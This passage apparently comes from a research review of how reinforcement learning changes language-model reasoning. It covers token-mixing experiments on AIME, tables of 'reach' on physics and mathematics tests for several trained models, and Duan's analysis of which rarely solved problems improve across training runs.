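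Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, reached a similar conclusion by mixing the outputs of two models. Reinforcement learning had raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the untrained model write each answer but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was about 4% of the time. Accuracy reached 18.4%, or 90.5% of the gain. Just making the untrained model start with the word "Alright", as the trained one did, recovered 35% of the gain. The mixture also solved 67.5% of the problems in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. The experiment shows that a small share of tokens accounts for most of the gain, but it doesn't prove that the untrained model already had the ability, because the trained model's tokens could carry something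 the untrained model didn't know.

### Models trained on hard problems

Few of the twenty recipes clearly involve filtering for hard problems. Yang describes only one training set as hard, the 9,000 mathematics problems used for QuestA, and KnowRL was trained on the same problems. e3's training moved to harder problems as its token limit was raised. Yang's summary gives only the size and subjects of the two Polaris models' training sets, so it doesn't show whether the problems were filtered by pass rate.

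The next table gives the results for these models and for JustRL and DeepMath, which started from the same model as QuestA and KnowRL. The last column counts the problems on the harder physics test that the trained model solved in at least four of eight attempts and that the starting model never solved despite finishing eight attempts.

| Model | Training problems | Reach, harder physics | Reach, competition mathematics | Clear new solves |
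|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestA | 9,000 hard, with partial solutions | 1.8 | 0.9 | 10 of 414 |
| KnowRL | The same problems, most with hints | 1.5 | 1.2 | 9 of 414 |
| JustRL, same starting model | 17,000 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 3 of 286 |
| DeepMath, same starting model | 103,000 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 1 of 414 |
| e3 | 15,000, harder later | −0.5 | −0.2 | 2 of 181 |
| Polaris, 1.7 billion parameters | 53,000 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2 of 378 |
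| Polaris, 4 billion parameters | 30,000 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2 of 315 |

QuestA and KnowRL had the highest reach of all twenty models on the harder physics test. Yang had a language model check their 19 clear new solves, and 13 passed. Their corrected reach was still the highest, at about 1.6 and 1.4 points. Their reach was unremarkable on competition mathematics, the subject they had trained on. The 14-billion-parameter version of AceReason-Nemotron had the highest reach there, at 2.1 points, and Yang doesn't describe its training data as hard.

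This is weak evidence for hard training problems, because the recipes differ in their algorithms, number of steps and token limits as well as their data. Yang suggests that QuestA and KnowRL may have gained from their shared problems rather than their hints, but none of the twenty models trained on those problems without hints. A lead of about one point also amounts to only seven problems on the harder physics test.

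### How much eight attempts can show

Reach is a net figure, so a model that learns some problems and forgets as many others has a reach near zero. Some of this turnover showed up on the harder physics test when Yang gave 19 of the pairs up to 24 more attempts at the problems that only one model had solved. The trained models again solved 162 problems that their starting models still failed, and the starting models again solved 70 that the trained models still failed. The net gain was about five problems out of 671 per pair, which is small but greater than chance would suggest.

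Reach is also smaller because it only counts problems on which the starting model finished all eight attempts. If the starting model gets seven answers wrong and runs out of tokens on the eighth, any improvement on that problem counts as finishing or reliability. In the sixteen pairs that Yang sampled a second time, such problems account for about a tenth of the gain in pairs where the starting model usually finished, and a third in pairs where it often ran out of tokens. Counting these problems as unsolved would raise ProRL's reach on the 300 physics problems to 6.7 points but leave every other model's reach below 2. When allowed 64,000 tokens, the starting models that had often run out solved 37 of 84 such problems, while those that had usually finished solved only 6 of 72.

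All the starting models could already reason at length, most of them after learning from a stronger model's solutions. That training had widened their coverage, so reinforcement learning may have had less to add than it would with an ordinary pretrained model. Model size may matter too. Four of the five models with at least 7 billion parameters had higher reach on the 300 physics problems than any smaller model, but the 32-billion-parameter model's reach fell from 1.3 points to 0.4 under a more lenient grader. In Yang's small training run, supplying physics knowledge did not help on new problems, though that run was much shorter than most of the released recipes.

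### Which rarely solved problems improve

In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) studied problems that the starting model solved between 1 and 25 times in 256 attempts, which most filters would classify as hard. Duan compared eight trained versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter model and ten of another, using 256 attempts per problem for most starting-model measurements and 64 for each trained model. Several of the first eight, including ProRL, are also among Yang's twenty. None of the test problems matched a problem in the public training sets that Duan checked.

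Separate runs tended to improve on the same problems, even when different groups had trained the models with different algorithms. To measure this, Duan split each starting model's runs into two halves, averaged each problem's gain within each half and correlated the two sets of averages. Duan used the result to estimate the highest correlation any prediction could be expected to reach with the average gain, about 0.9 for both starting models.

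Part of that agreement comes from regression to the mean. If the starting model scored low on a problem by chance in its 256 attempts, every trained version will seem to have improved on that problem. When Duan used separate samples of the starting model for the two sides of each comparison, the figures fell to 0.80 and 0.84, so most of the agreement is real. But this agreement is for averages over several runs. In any single run, the shared pattern explained only 28% to 36% of the variation in gains between problems. Sampling noise explained another 5% to 7%, and the rest was particular to that run.

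Which problems improved also depended on the starting model. The correlation between the two starting models' gains on each problem was only 0.25, although runs from the same starting model agreed strongly. A language model's labels for topic, number of steps and need for a key insight barely predicted which problems improved.

The starting pass rate also predicted the gain poorly, with correlations of 0.19 and 0.29. Pass rates ranged only from 0.4% to 10%, which would weaken any correlation, but a filter for hard problems has to choose within that range. Whether a larger model from the same family could solve the problem predicted the gain better, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.45. That gives some support to recipes like Guru's, which use a stronger model to decide which hard problems to keep.

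Duan held out each run in turn and predicted its gains from one checkpoint that a different recipe had produced from the same starting model. This was the best predictor, with average correlations of 0.52 and 0.34, compared with 0.36 and 0.17 for the best measure taken from the starting model itself. It did better for 17 of the 18 runs. A team could therefore rank hard problems by how much an earlier trained version had improved on them. Duan tested this only on problems the models had not trained on, so the ranking predicts which problems a model will improve on, not which ones are worth training on.
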